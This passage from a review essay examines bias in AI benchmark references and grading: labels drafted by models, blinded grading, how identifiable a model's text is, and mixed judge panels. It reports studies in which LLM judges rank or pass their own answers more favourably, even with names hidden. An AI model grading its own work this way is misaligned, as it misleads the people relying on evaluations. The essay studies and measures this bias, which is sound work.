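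GPT-3.5 matched patients' notes to suitable calculators, and GPT-4 extracted the values that each calculator needed. Medical professionals then verified and corrected those values, and scripts calculated the final answers. 21 calculators had no usable notes, so the builders used artificial ones, some from templates and some written by clinicians.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the original labels in three steps. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each label five times, giving it the extracted values and scoring rule behind the label and letting it search the web. They flagged the 279 labels (26.6%) in which at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. A physician examined seven of the flagged cases and agreed with the criticism every time.

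Next, Gemini recalculated every answer from the notes and the question alone. The researchers hid the original label to avoid anchoring the model. An answer generally counted only if at least four of five runs agreed, which left 887 usable answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and Gemini marked another 66 scores as impossible to calculate from the notes. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set. The true rate could be higher, since the 160 questions without a settled answer were probably among the hardest.

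Three physicians answered 50 of the questions on which the original labels and Gemini's new ones differed most, without seeing either label. Their answers matched the original label in 10 cases and the new one in 37. Because these were the most disputed questions, the result doesn't mean that only 20% of the benchmark's original labels were right. Only one physician answered each question, and doctors make mistakes in such calculations too, but their answers give good reason to prefer the new labels where the two differ.

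Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels on the 887 questions, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised ones. Errors in the original labels had made these models look less accurate than they were. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues did not rescore GPT-4, which had drafted the original labels, so it isn't clear whether its mistakes in those labels had raised its own score.

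The audit also doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. It describes three kinds of error. In the first, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a patient's haemoglobin for albumin, a different blood protein, and recorded a physiologically impossible value. A professional checking extracted values should have caught this, and may have missed it by trusting the draft. In the second, a script counted part of a coma score twice, which was outside the professionals' job to check. In the third, the question asked for a correction meant for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low, which may also have been outside their job. Measuring anchoring would have required a second group of professionals who extracted the values from scratch.

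The audit does show that a gold standard can be described as "verified by medical professionals" even though a quarter of its labels are probably wrong. What a check covers matters as much as who does it. An expert who confirms that each sentence of a merged answer is true hasn't confirmed that the answer is complete, or that it would have looked the same without the drafts.

Errors that pass a check can also spread to new models through training. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's. Late in training, the first copy averaged 38.4% on the physicians' 50 questions and the second averaged 51.9%. Developers who train on a benchmark's references may teach new models the habits of the model that wrote the drafts. Those models would then do well on the benchmark even though they didn't contribute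 to it.

MedCalc-Bench's developers began releasing corrected versions in November 2025. Later work such as *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release because of the audits. Other researchers kept using the old labels. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues tried to reproduce the MedCalc-Bench results that Anthropic published in January 2026 and concluded that the company had probably used the original version.

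### Better references that are still biased

Defenders of AI drafts can reply that experts working alone also make poor references, mostly by leaving things out. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) provides decent evidence for this. In that project, people labelled sentences in several languages for what they reveal about the speaker, and the researchers re-examined cases where the human labels and a model's disagreed. The people had rarely applied a label wrongly, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but they had often found only about half of the sentences that should have had one. For instance, they missed an Italian remark about a dish not looking vegetarian, which the model labelled as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian.

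The figure of one half overstates how much people miss, because it comes from a set chosen for disagreements. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the annotators had been working through more than 10,000 items. Still, a draft can help people catch what they would otherwise miss. The researchers showed people the model's answer only after they had given their own, which kept some of that benefit without the usual risk.

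The MedCalc-Bench audit also supports the reply, since Gemini's recalculated labels were much closer to the physicians' answers than the original labels were. The finding that experts preferred pooled rubrics to human-written ones supports it too. The anchoring experiments don't show that experts should never look at AI output.

But a reference can become more accurate and complete while becoming less fair. In the earlier example, ten points are true, model A makes points 1 to 6, and model C makes points 5 to 10. An expert working alone thinks of points 3 to 8. Both models cover four of these six points, so they tie at 67%, as they should. If the same expert instead starts from A's draft, keeps all six of its points and adds points 7 and 8, the reference contains eight true points instead of six and nothing false, but A now scores 75% and C scores 50%.

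The second reference is a better answer to the question but worse for comparing A with C, because the draft determined which of the missing points the expert would fill in. Experts asked which reference is more comprehensive would choose the second, so their answers would not reveal the problem. Berzak and colleagues' results include a real example. Where both parsers agreed on a relation, the judges found the approved version about as good as the human one, yet approving such choices still raised the parsers' scores.

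Showing the expert several drafts may weaken the influence of any one of them. When two drafts disagree, the expert has to make a decision, and may look something up. When all the drafts make the same point, or leave out the same one, nothing prompts the expert to stop and think. Merging several models' answers could therefore reduce each contributing model's advantage but do little about the tendencies the models share.

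## What hiding the source model does and does not remove

Hiding the models' names from experts and graders is cheap and worth doing, but it only removes bias that depends on knowing the source.

### Who can be blinded and which biases that stops

A benchmark builder can hide the source model from the expert who merges the answers, the human grader or the LLM judge. A model can gain an advantage with each of them through its reputation or through the style, phrasing or content of its answers.

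An expert who has heard that one company's model is the best at medicine may trust its answers more when the name is visible. Hiding the name removes this effect unless the model's style reveals the source, for example if it always opens with a bold summary. Phrasing can help a model even if nobody thinks about who wrote the text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which LLM judges gave higher ratings to text they found easier to predict. A model also benefits whenever the reference already contains the points it makes.

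| Source of advantage | Expert who merges | Human grader | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation of a named model | Hiding names stops it | Hiding names stops it | Hiding names stops it |
| Recognisable style | Remains, but rewriting weakens it | Remains, but rewriting weakens it | Remains, and the judge may recognise its own style |
| Familiar phrasing | Remains | Remains | Remains, and is probably strongest for the judge's own text |
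| Content | Remains, because every passage comes from a contributor | Remains, because the reference decides what earns credit | Remains, for the same reason |

Most of the bias in a merged reference comes from its content, which hiding the models' names does not change. In the earlier worked example, the reference merged from A's and B's answers put A 25 points ahead of C, although a fair test would score them equally. A grader who sees no names and makes no mistakes still gives A that lead, because the scores are correct against that reference. If a grader who saw the names would have given A another 5 points for its reputation, hiding them reduces A's lead from 30 points to 25.

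*Response drift across frontier large language models* describes a fairly careful form of blinded grading. Participants rated 620 responses from ten models on a scale of 1 to 5, with the model's name hidden and a specialist-written reference answer beside each response. If the references had instead come from merging the ten models' answers, hiding the names would not have removed the contributing models' advantage. The blinding was also imperfect, because the participants had put the questions to the models themselves and may have remembered some of the answers.

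Blinding the expert who merges the answers can do more, because it can change the reference itself. In the worked example, a false claim that only A made raised A's lead over C from 25 points to 33. If the expert accepted that claim out of respect for A's developer, hiding the name might have kept it out of the reference. But it wouldn't have helped the expert think of the two points that A and B both missed. In Berzak and colleagues' study, the reviewers didn't know where their drafts came from, and each parser still scored higher against the gold standard that began as its own output.

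Some builders also try to remove style. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that strips names, model-specific formatting and stylistic markers "where possible", and shuffles the answers separately for each LLM judge. But putting every answer into one format may hurt a system whose answers depended on their original layout, as Hwang and colleagues suspected in one case.

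### Judges that favour their own answers without seeing names

Ansari and colleagues ran the most direct test of blinding with recent LLM judges. They took 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, and had eight models answer each one, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese model family Qwen.

The same eight models then acted as judges. Each judge read all eight answers to a question, in random order and without model names. It scored them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. Judges were told not to try to identify the models. They had no reference answer, so the experiment measures their own bias. In a benchmark with a merged reference, that bias would add to any contributor advantage.

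The main measure is Answer Rank Bias, which compares how different judges rank the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive bias means a judge favours its own answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the bias is +3. A model can't get a high bias just by writing good answers, because the other judges would rank those answers highly too.

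With names hidden, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer can move at most seven positions in a list of eight, so this is about 17% of the possible range. All eight judges favoured themselves, but by very different amounts:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Share of competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
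| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually did too, so its bias was below average. The two Qwen models' answers rarely ranked first, even when those models were judging, but each model still ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did.

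Raw scores can hide a judge's preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them more than two positions higher. This can happen when a judge scores every model strictly, so checking only for inflated scores would have missed the bias.

The researchers then had the judges rank the answers to 200 of the questions again, this time with each answer labelled with its model's name. Hiding the names did not reduce the bias on those questions, which was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The difference of 0.09 is small but probably real (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15), and it is in the opposite direction from what most people would expect.

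The bias didn't depend on the scoring criteria either. When the judges ranked answers to 100 questions on overall quality alone, the bias was 1.26 positions. In a separate test with 200 simulated consultations, where the models played the doctor, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer doesn't rule out bias-free explanations. A judge might rank its own answer higher because it correctly recognizes a merit that the other judges miss. For example, a model with information about a recent drug warning will include the warning in its answer and will also give credit for it as a judge. A review by physicians was still incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published, which left this important question open.

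But the eight judges can't all be right about their own answers. In any single ranking, answers beat exactly half of their competitors on average, so the true average position has to be 4.5. The shares in the table average 65%, which puts the judges' own answers at an average position of 3.4. So as a group, the judges overrate their own answers by about one position, whatever the physicians conclude. The physicians could show which judges are responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94, for example, might be mostly bias or partly good medical judgment.

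A smaller limitation is that each model answered each question once and each judge ranked each set of answers once, so some of the differences between judges may not repeat. Another is that judges favoured the two answers from their own family by 1.27 positions on average, but this figure includes each judge's own answer, so it can't show whether a judge favours the other model in its family.

### Experiments in which labels do matter

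Other experiments found that telling a judge the source changes its scores a good deal. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. No model had written anything, so no judge could recognise its own writing style.

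Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. But some of the models had made better selections, which other judges also scored highly. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. Individual judges still differed a lot, so the result suggests no self-preference on average but doesn't rule it out in individual judges.

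The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and told the judge that each was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, and who had really made it had no significant effect. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

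A follow-up using research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style found a smaller effect. The label raised overall ratings by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12, so it doesn't simply make a judge more generous. An older paper, *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), similarly found that GPT-4o showed little self-preference when it judged blind and much more when it knew which answer was its own.

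These results may differ from Ansari and colleagues' partly because the medical judges read full answers, so they could favour their own style or medical opinions without any label. The judges of story ingredients had much less information, so a label could influence them more. Chae and colleagues' simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but the judges apparently either didn't detect the differences between models or weren't influenced by them.

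The labels also differed. "Your own selection" is unambiguous, whereas a judge can recognise its own answer from a model name only if it knows its own name. A real name also carries a reputation, which can work against self-preference. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put true and false names on texts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Gemini's preference for its own texts rose from 11% to 51% when they carried Claude's name, and Claude's texts fell from 60% to 18% when they carried Gemini's. If the medical judges associated a competitor's name with quality, seeing it could have offset any extra favour for themselves.

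The judging task may also matter, because the medical judges ranked eight answers side by side and the others scored one item at a time. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) had five models score one another's written reasoning about merchant risk, and hiding real names again changed little. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score for its own work went from 9.34 to 9.16. These explanations are all guesses until somebody tests both kinds of label on the same answers.

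Labels affect people too, sometimes more than they affect models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. The researchers told one group that a human had written the comments, another that an AI had, and two more that humans and AI had worked together. They gave a fifth group no source.

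Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings in all three conditions. Three LLM judges that saw the same labels hardly changed their ratings. If experts treat a trusted AI model as these people treated a human author, seeing the model's name would mostly make them more lenient toward its weak passages, which they are supposed to remove when merging answers.

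It is hard to predict whether an AI label will raise or lower ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labeled as involving AI. But in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist.

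In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) found no difference between doctors' ratings of AI answers when they knew the source and when it was hidden (p = 0.90). This is weak evidence that source labels don't matter, because only five doctors took part and they rated different questions in the two conditions.

These experiments compare human and AI labels. They don't show whether experts would treat a draft labelled "OpenAI" differently from one labelled "Google", which is the comparison that matters when merging answers. Hiding the names is still a sensible precaution, because a builder can't know in advance which names the experts will favour.

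### How easily a text reveals its source

Removing a model's name from an answer achieves less if the text still reveals which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell apart answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. After training on 10,000 examples from each model, it identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

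They then removed different kinds of evidence and retrained the program each time. Given only the formatting, such as headings, bold text and bullet points, with every word replaced by a placeholder, it was still right 73.1% of the time. Given only the words, in random order, it was right 88.9% of the time. A common template like the one Wang and colleagues used for DeepER-MedQA therefore removes some clues but leaves strong ones in the choice of words.

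Accuracy at identifying the source model was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Only a one-paragraph summary lowered it substantially, to 58.1%. A summary loses most of the original wording, so the remaining accuracy suggests that models also differ in the content of their answers. Scoring against a merged reference rewards that difference, and rewriting can't hide it without changing the content.

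Newer models are also identifiable. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested one model from each of eight families with a simpler program and about 800 prompts. The program identified the right model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Accuracy was still 55.9% after the researchers had another model paraphrase every answer in full and removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Few benchmark builders would alter their reference answers this much, because experts would find the result unpleasant to read.

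Closely related models are harder to tell apart. When Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. A blinded expert might therefore recognise a model's family but not its version, which is enough for the company's reputation to affect the expert's judgement.

These programs show how much information the text contains about which model wrote it, and a person will use only part of that information. An expert who reads a few hundred answers has far fewer examples to learn from and is never told which guesses were right. But many experts now use one or two of these models every day, and an expert who recognises even one model can favour it.

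### Disguising the author

If a judge favours text that it recognises as its own, disguising the text should reduce that bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model picked an option and explained its choice, and a judge then compared its own answer with a competitor's. The researchers looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. In those cases, judges were much more likely to prefer their own answer if they recognised it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

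The researchers had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges somewhat worse at recognising their own work and somewhat better at judging it. When its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, Mistral Small chose the correct one 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%, and GPT-OSS 20B did so 31.4% of the time, up from 28.3%. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality, so the judges weren't just reacting to worse writing. Both judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

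Self-preference rose when the researchers disguised the answers more thoroughly, by having each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both were in the judge's own style. They had expected self-preference to fall further. The judges also became better at picking out their own answers. Without the difference in style, a judge could still tell which answer it agreed with, and it chose that one.

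Style still mattered to some judges. The three stronger ones accepted a competitor's correct option more often when it came with their own explanation. But the paraphrasing experiment shows why blinding has a limit. A judge with a mistaken belief will tend to include it in its own answer and approve of it when grading, however well someone disguises the text. The same may be true of the medical judges, which would help explain their strong self-preference with names hidden.

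Replacing words with synonyms to disguise a response's source leaves all the key points in place, so a response from a model that contributed to the merged reference matches it as well as before. Rewriting the reference could remove any advantage the model gets from shared wording, but not its advantage in content.

### Testing whether blinding worked

The simplest way to test whether hiding the source model worked is to ask graders to guess the source of each answer and compare their accuracy with chance. Two medical studies show why this is worth doing.

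Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared answers from doctors and the older ChatGPT 3.5 to 70 questions about medicines. They removed sentences that revealed the source, such as those in which the chatbot called itself an AI, and put the two answers to each question in random order. Three evaluators identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases, when chance would give about 35. The researchers concluded that the evaluators were effectively not blinded. Length was one obvious clue, as the median answer was 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the doctors.

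Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, gave physicians four answers to each of 50 questions about radiotherapy, three from specialists and one from a model. The physicians guessed "AI" for 72% of the model's answers and 22% of the specialists'. With perfect blinding, those two rates would be about equal, even if the physicians favoured one label.

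Both studies asked people to tell humans from AI and used models that are now old. People probably find it harder to tell one AI model from another, but a benchmark builder can test this the same way.

Suppose a grader reads 40 answers, eight from each of five models, and guesses the source of each one. Random guessing would get eight right on average. It would get 13 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score of 13 would be a warning sign that the blinding had failed. It would get 11 or more right about 16% of the time, so if the grader scores 11, the blinding seems to have worked.

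But the total can hide a problem with one model. Suppose six of the grader's 11 correct guesses were for the eight answers that model A wrote, and the grader also guessed "A" for four of the other 32. It then named A for 75% of A's answers and 13% of the rest, which is good evidence that it can recognise A. If several graders took part, the builder could compare the scores A's answers got from graders who recognised them with the scores they got from graders who didn't.

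Guesses can also beat chance because a grader who believes that A is the best model may guess "A" for every excellent answer, and will often be right if A is the best. It helps to ask graders why they made each guess. A builder should also collect the guesses after the scores, because asking first encourages graders to think about the source while grading. With an LLM judge, the builder can ask for the guesses in a separate session, as Mahbub and Feng did.

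How a builder labels the answers can also make their source easier to recognise. Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025), in *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, had 16 scientists grade five models' answers to ten questions, with the names removed and the formatting made uniform. But they grouped each model's ten answers as one numbered exam, so a scientist who recognised the model behind one answer would know the source of the other nine. They report no test of whether anyone did. Shuffling the labels for each question would have limited the effect of recognising one answer.

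## When the automatic grader is related to a contributor

Ansari and colleagues found that an LLM judge can favour its own answers even when names are hidden. In a benchmark with a merged reference, the judge may also be a contributor or belong to the same model family as one. A single score then combines the judge's own bias with the advantage contributors get from the merged reference.

### How the roles can overlap

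| Overlap | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | No bias from a shared role, though unrelated models still share some habits |
| The scored model contributed, and the judge is unrelated to any contributor | Contributor advantage |
| The judge is the scored model, and it did not contribute | Self-preference |
| The judge contributed, and the scored model is an outside model | A judge that shares the reference's mistakes and omissions |
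| The judge and the scored model are two different contributors | Contributor advantage, and a judge that shares the reference's mistakes |
| One model contributed, is under test and is the judge | All of these biases |

The same overlaps arise, probably in a weaker form, when the models are only relatives, such as two versions of Gemini.

A judge that contributed to the reference can grade unfairly even when it scores another model's answer. Suppose the judge supplied a false claim that the experts left in the reference. If an outside model contradicts that claim, an unrelated judge might notice that the reference is wrong, but the contributor will probably repeat its mistake and mark the outside model down.

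Contributor advantage and self-preference are easy to confuse because both raise the same model's score. In the earlier worked example, A and C each make six of the ten true points, and a reference merged from A's and B's answers puts A 25 points ahead. Now suppose a judge related to A grades C correctly but wrongly gives A credit for 20% of the reference points that A misses. If A's true coverage is c and the rate of false credit is f, then:

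A's measured coverage = c + f(1 − c)

With the merged reference, this is 75% + 20% × 25%, or 80%.

| Reference | A's lead over C with an unrelated judge | A's lead over C with a judge related to A |
|---|---|---|
| All ten true points | 0 | 8 points |
| Merged from A and B | 25 points | 30 points |

A builder who suspects self-preference might replace the judge, see A's lead fall from 30 points to 25, and wrongly conclude that the remaining 25 are real, when they come from the merged reference. The merged reference alone gives A 25 points and the related judge alone gives it 8, but together they give it 30 rather than 33, because the merged reference contains less material that A missed and so leaves the judge less to credit wrongly.

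### Whether a reference restrains self-preference

A reference gives the judge something besides its own opinion to check an answer against, so it should reduce self-preference. An early test seemed to confirm this. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024), Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 100 questions from each of three existing question sets. The same models then marked all the answers true or false using the sets' own reference answers. The researchers saw no significant self-preference and attributed this to the references.

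That result is now mostly of historical interest. The models are old, many of the questions have short factual answers, and Badshah and Sajjad give no effect size for the bias. They report how closely each judge agreed with people, but agreement doesn't show the direction of the errors. On one set of trivia questions, Llama agreed with people less about its own answers (a kappa of 0.69) than about the other two models' (0.87 and 0.93), but it could have been either too harsh or too lenient on itself.

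Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference given to the judge. They first corrected GPT-4's faulty MT-Bench references. Six models each answered 160 business and finance questions and 40 MT-Bench questions, and experts judged whether each of the 1,200 responses was correct. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, each judge picked the correct response from a pair, with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

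| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o graded better with its own answer as the reference when that answer was right, and seems to have graded worse when it was wrong. A human-written reference improved its grading in both cases, by far the most on questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly.

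The correctness of the reference mattered more than whether a person had written it. When the five judges graded single responses to questions that GPT-4o could answer, their agreement with experts was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. This difference could be due to chance. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Judges occasionally detected such an error and did not follow the reference. A judge that had made the same error itself would presumably do this less often.

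This is good news for builders who have experts check model outputs, but a judge can agree well with experts on average and still favour one model. Krumdick and colleagues also found that, on average, judges passed incorrect responses more often when the responses were their own than when they came from other models, whichever kind of reference the judges had. The gap was especially large with no reference or with the judge's own answer as the reference, and a human-written reference narrowed it. They warn that giving a judge its own answers as references makes self-preference worse than giving it none, and that checking those answers may not remove the problem.

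A reference reduces self-preference, but it works best when it comes from a source other than the judge. The experiment used questions with definite answers, and each model-written reference came from a single model. A merged reference with a fifth of its material from the judge might have a much smaller effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much smaller.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether splitting a reference into small yes-or-no criteria leaves a judge little room for favouritism. They used 12 models from five families, each acting as both contestant and judge. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test, so they knew the true verdict on every criterion.

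For each judge, they looked only at criteria that a response really failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate for the judge's own responses / false-pass rate for unrelated models' responses

A judge that is equally lenient with every model has a ratio of 1. On the coding tests, most judges were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, GPT-OSS-120B's was 6.0 and GPT-5's was 20.2 (95% interval 16.6 to 24.6). GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It made relatively few mistakes, but they were heavily in its own favour.

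A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the responses by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no bias. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect for some judges, but not most of it for GPT-5.

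The effect was much weaker on the simpler instructions about form. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these ratios were statistically significant, and the highest was about 1.5.

The researchers then used HealthBench, whose criteria were written by people, so no contestant had contributed to them. Many criteria are matters of opinion, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself 10.9. Others showed no bias toward themselves, and Gemma 3 12B marked itself down by 2.1 points. The measured bias is probably too small because the five-judge vote includes a relative of every contestant.

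The results for relatives are harder to interpret. As a judge, Gemma 3 4B raised the scores of its two larger relatives by 8.5 and 5.8 points. Those relatives raised Gemma 3 4B's score by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but several unrelated Llama and Qwen judges raised it by 3.2 to 4.9. The larger Gemma models may therefore have made the same mistake as other judges rather than favoring a relative.

Self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. A merged medical reference often contains such criteria, for example that a good answer should tell the patient when to seek urgent care. A contestant that is also the judge could gain a few points from self-preference, in addition to the few points of coverage that contributors to *AstaBench*'s pooled rubrics gained.

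### When a model writes the criteria

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues report that GER-Eval, a 2026 project, found that rubrics from the same model were consistent with each other, but rubrics from different models diverged considerably. It may therefore matter which model writes the criteria, because they may reflect that model's standard for a good answer, which related models are more likely to share.

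Other evidence makes the contrast less sharp. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training safer AI agents, compared rubrics by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 on 200 training examples. The rubrics produced broadly similar patterns of scores, and a version revised by people was stricter. Rubrics from a single system can also produce different scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes three independently generated rubrics for each programming task in a set. Scores for the same work varied about four times as much between rubrics as they did when a judge reused one rubric. Some of the apparent difference between two models' rubrics may therefore be variation that would also occur between two rubrics from the same model.

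Judges may also be slightly more accurate with rubrics written by their own model. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted people's preferences between AI-generated images with 75.9% accuracy without a rubric, 78.3% with GPT-5's rubrics and 79.2% with its own. The 0.9-point gap between the two sets of rubrics may be chance, and it concerns accuracy, not favouritism. But it gives builders a reason to have one model both write the rubric and grade with it, which is the arrangement most likely to combine the two biases. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that giving them more computation didn't close the gap.

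*ProfBench* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers for DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark on which it was also tested. It came far ahead of every other model, with more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of four measures. On *ProfBench*, whose builders banned language models from every stage of annotation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.3%, behind GPT-5 with 65.9% and o3 with 61.4%. A large contributor advantage would produce this contrast, but the contrast isn't proof of one, because the two benchmarks set different tasks.

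*ProfBench* also offers a way to compare judges when the criteria are human-written. For three models' responses, its builders calculated how much more often a judge passed a criterion than people did. The bias index is the gap between the highest and lowest of these three differences:

bias index = largest difference − smallest difference

A judge gets a low index if it passes every model's responses too often by a similar amount. GPT-4.1 passed the three models' responses 4.6 to 5.5 percentage points more often than people did, so its index is only 0.9. That suits a ranking, because raising every model's score equally doesn't change their order.

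But a high index doesn't necessarily mean self-preference. With o3 as the judge at medium reasoning effort, the difference was 3.0 points for its own responses, 1.5 for Grok 4's and 0.8 for DeepSeek R1's, for an index of 2.2. Grok 4 had a similar index as a judge, 1.8, but it favoured DeepSeek R1 most, not itself. The index also doesn't cover models outside the three. The builders chose OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as their judge, which had an index of only 0.5, but they didn't measure whether it favours GPT-5, the OpenAI model it placed first.

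### What a mixed panel cancels

Many benchmark builders average the verdicts of several judges, so the mix of model families among the judges matters. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare pairs of answers from the same four families, for a total of 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts. No judge was given its own answers, and any answer from its family came from a different model. All the models were older and open-weight, and the judges had no reference answers.

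Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers mixes favouritism with answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 16.0 points, while the Yi judge appeared to show no favouritism, at −0.4. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so every judge tended to prefer Qwen's. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family, much as Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore received 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges.

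Across the four families, the extra support ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Allowing for human opinions of the answers didn't reduce it. Relatives' text was more predictable to the judges, and this predictability was closely associated with the favouritism, though the study can't show that it was the cause. The true effect may be larger than 6.7 points, because the researchers counted a comparison as a tie if the judge changed its choice when they swapped the order of the answers. This happened in 55.4% of comparisons, and counting them as ties hides any preference for a relative.

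In a panel with one judge from each of the four families, every contestant is related to one judge, whose score counts for a quarter of the result, so Gemma keeps an advantage of about 2.1 points and Llama about 0.9. Most of the favouritism cancels when the two are compared, but a contestant from a fifth family would be related to no judge and would start behind both.

Unbalanced panels do worse than balanced ones. When one judge came from the same model family as a contestant, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these changes, because any change of judges will alter some close decisions.

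Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. The quality of the judges helped more than their variety, so adding a weak judge just to balance a panel may be a mistake.

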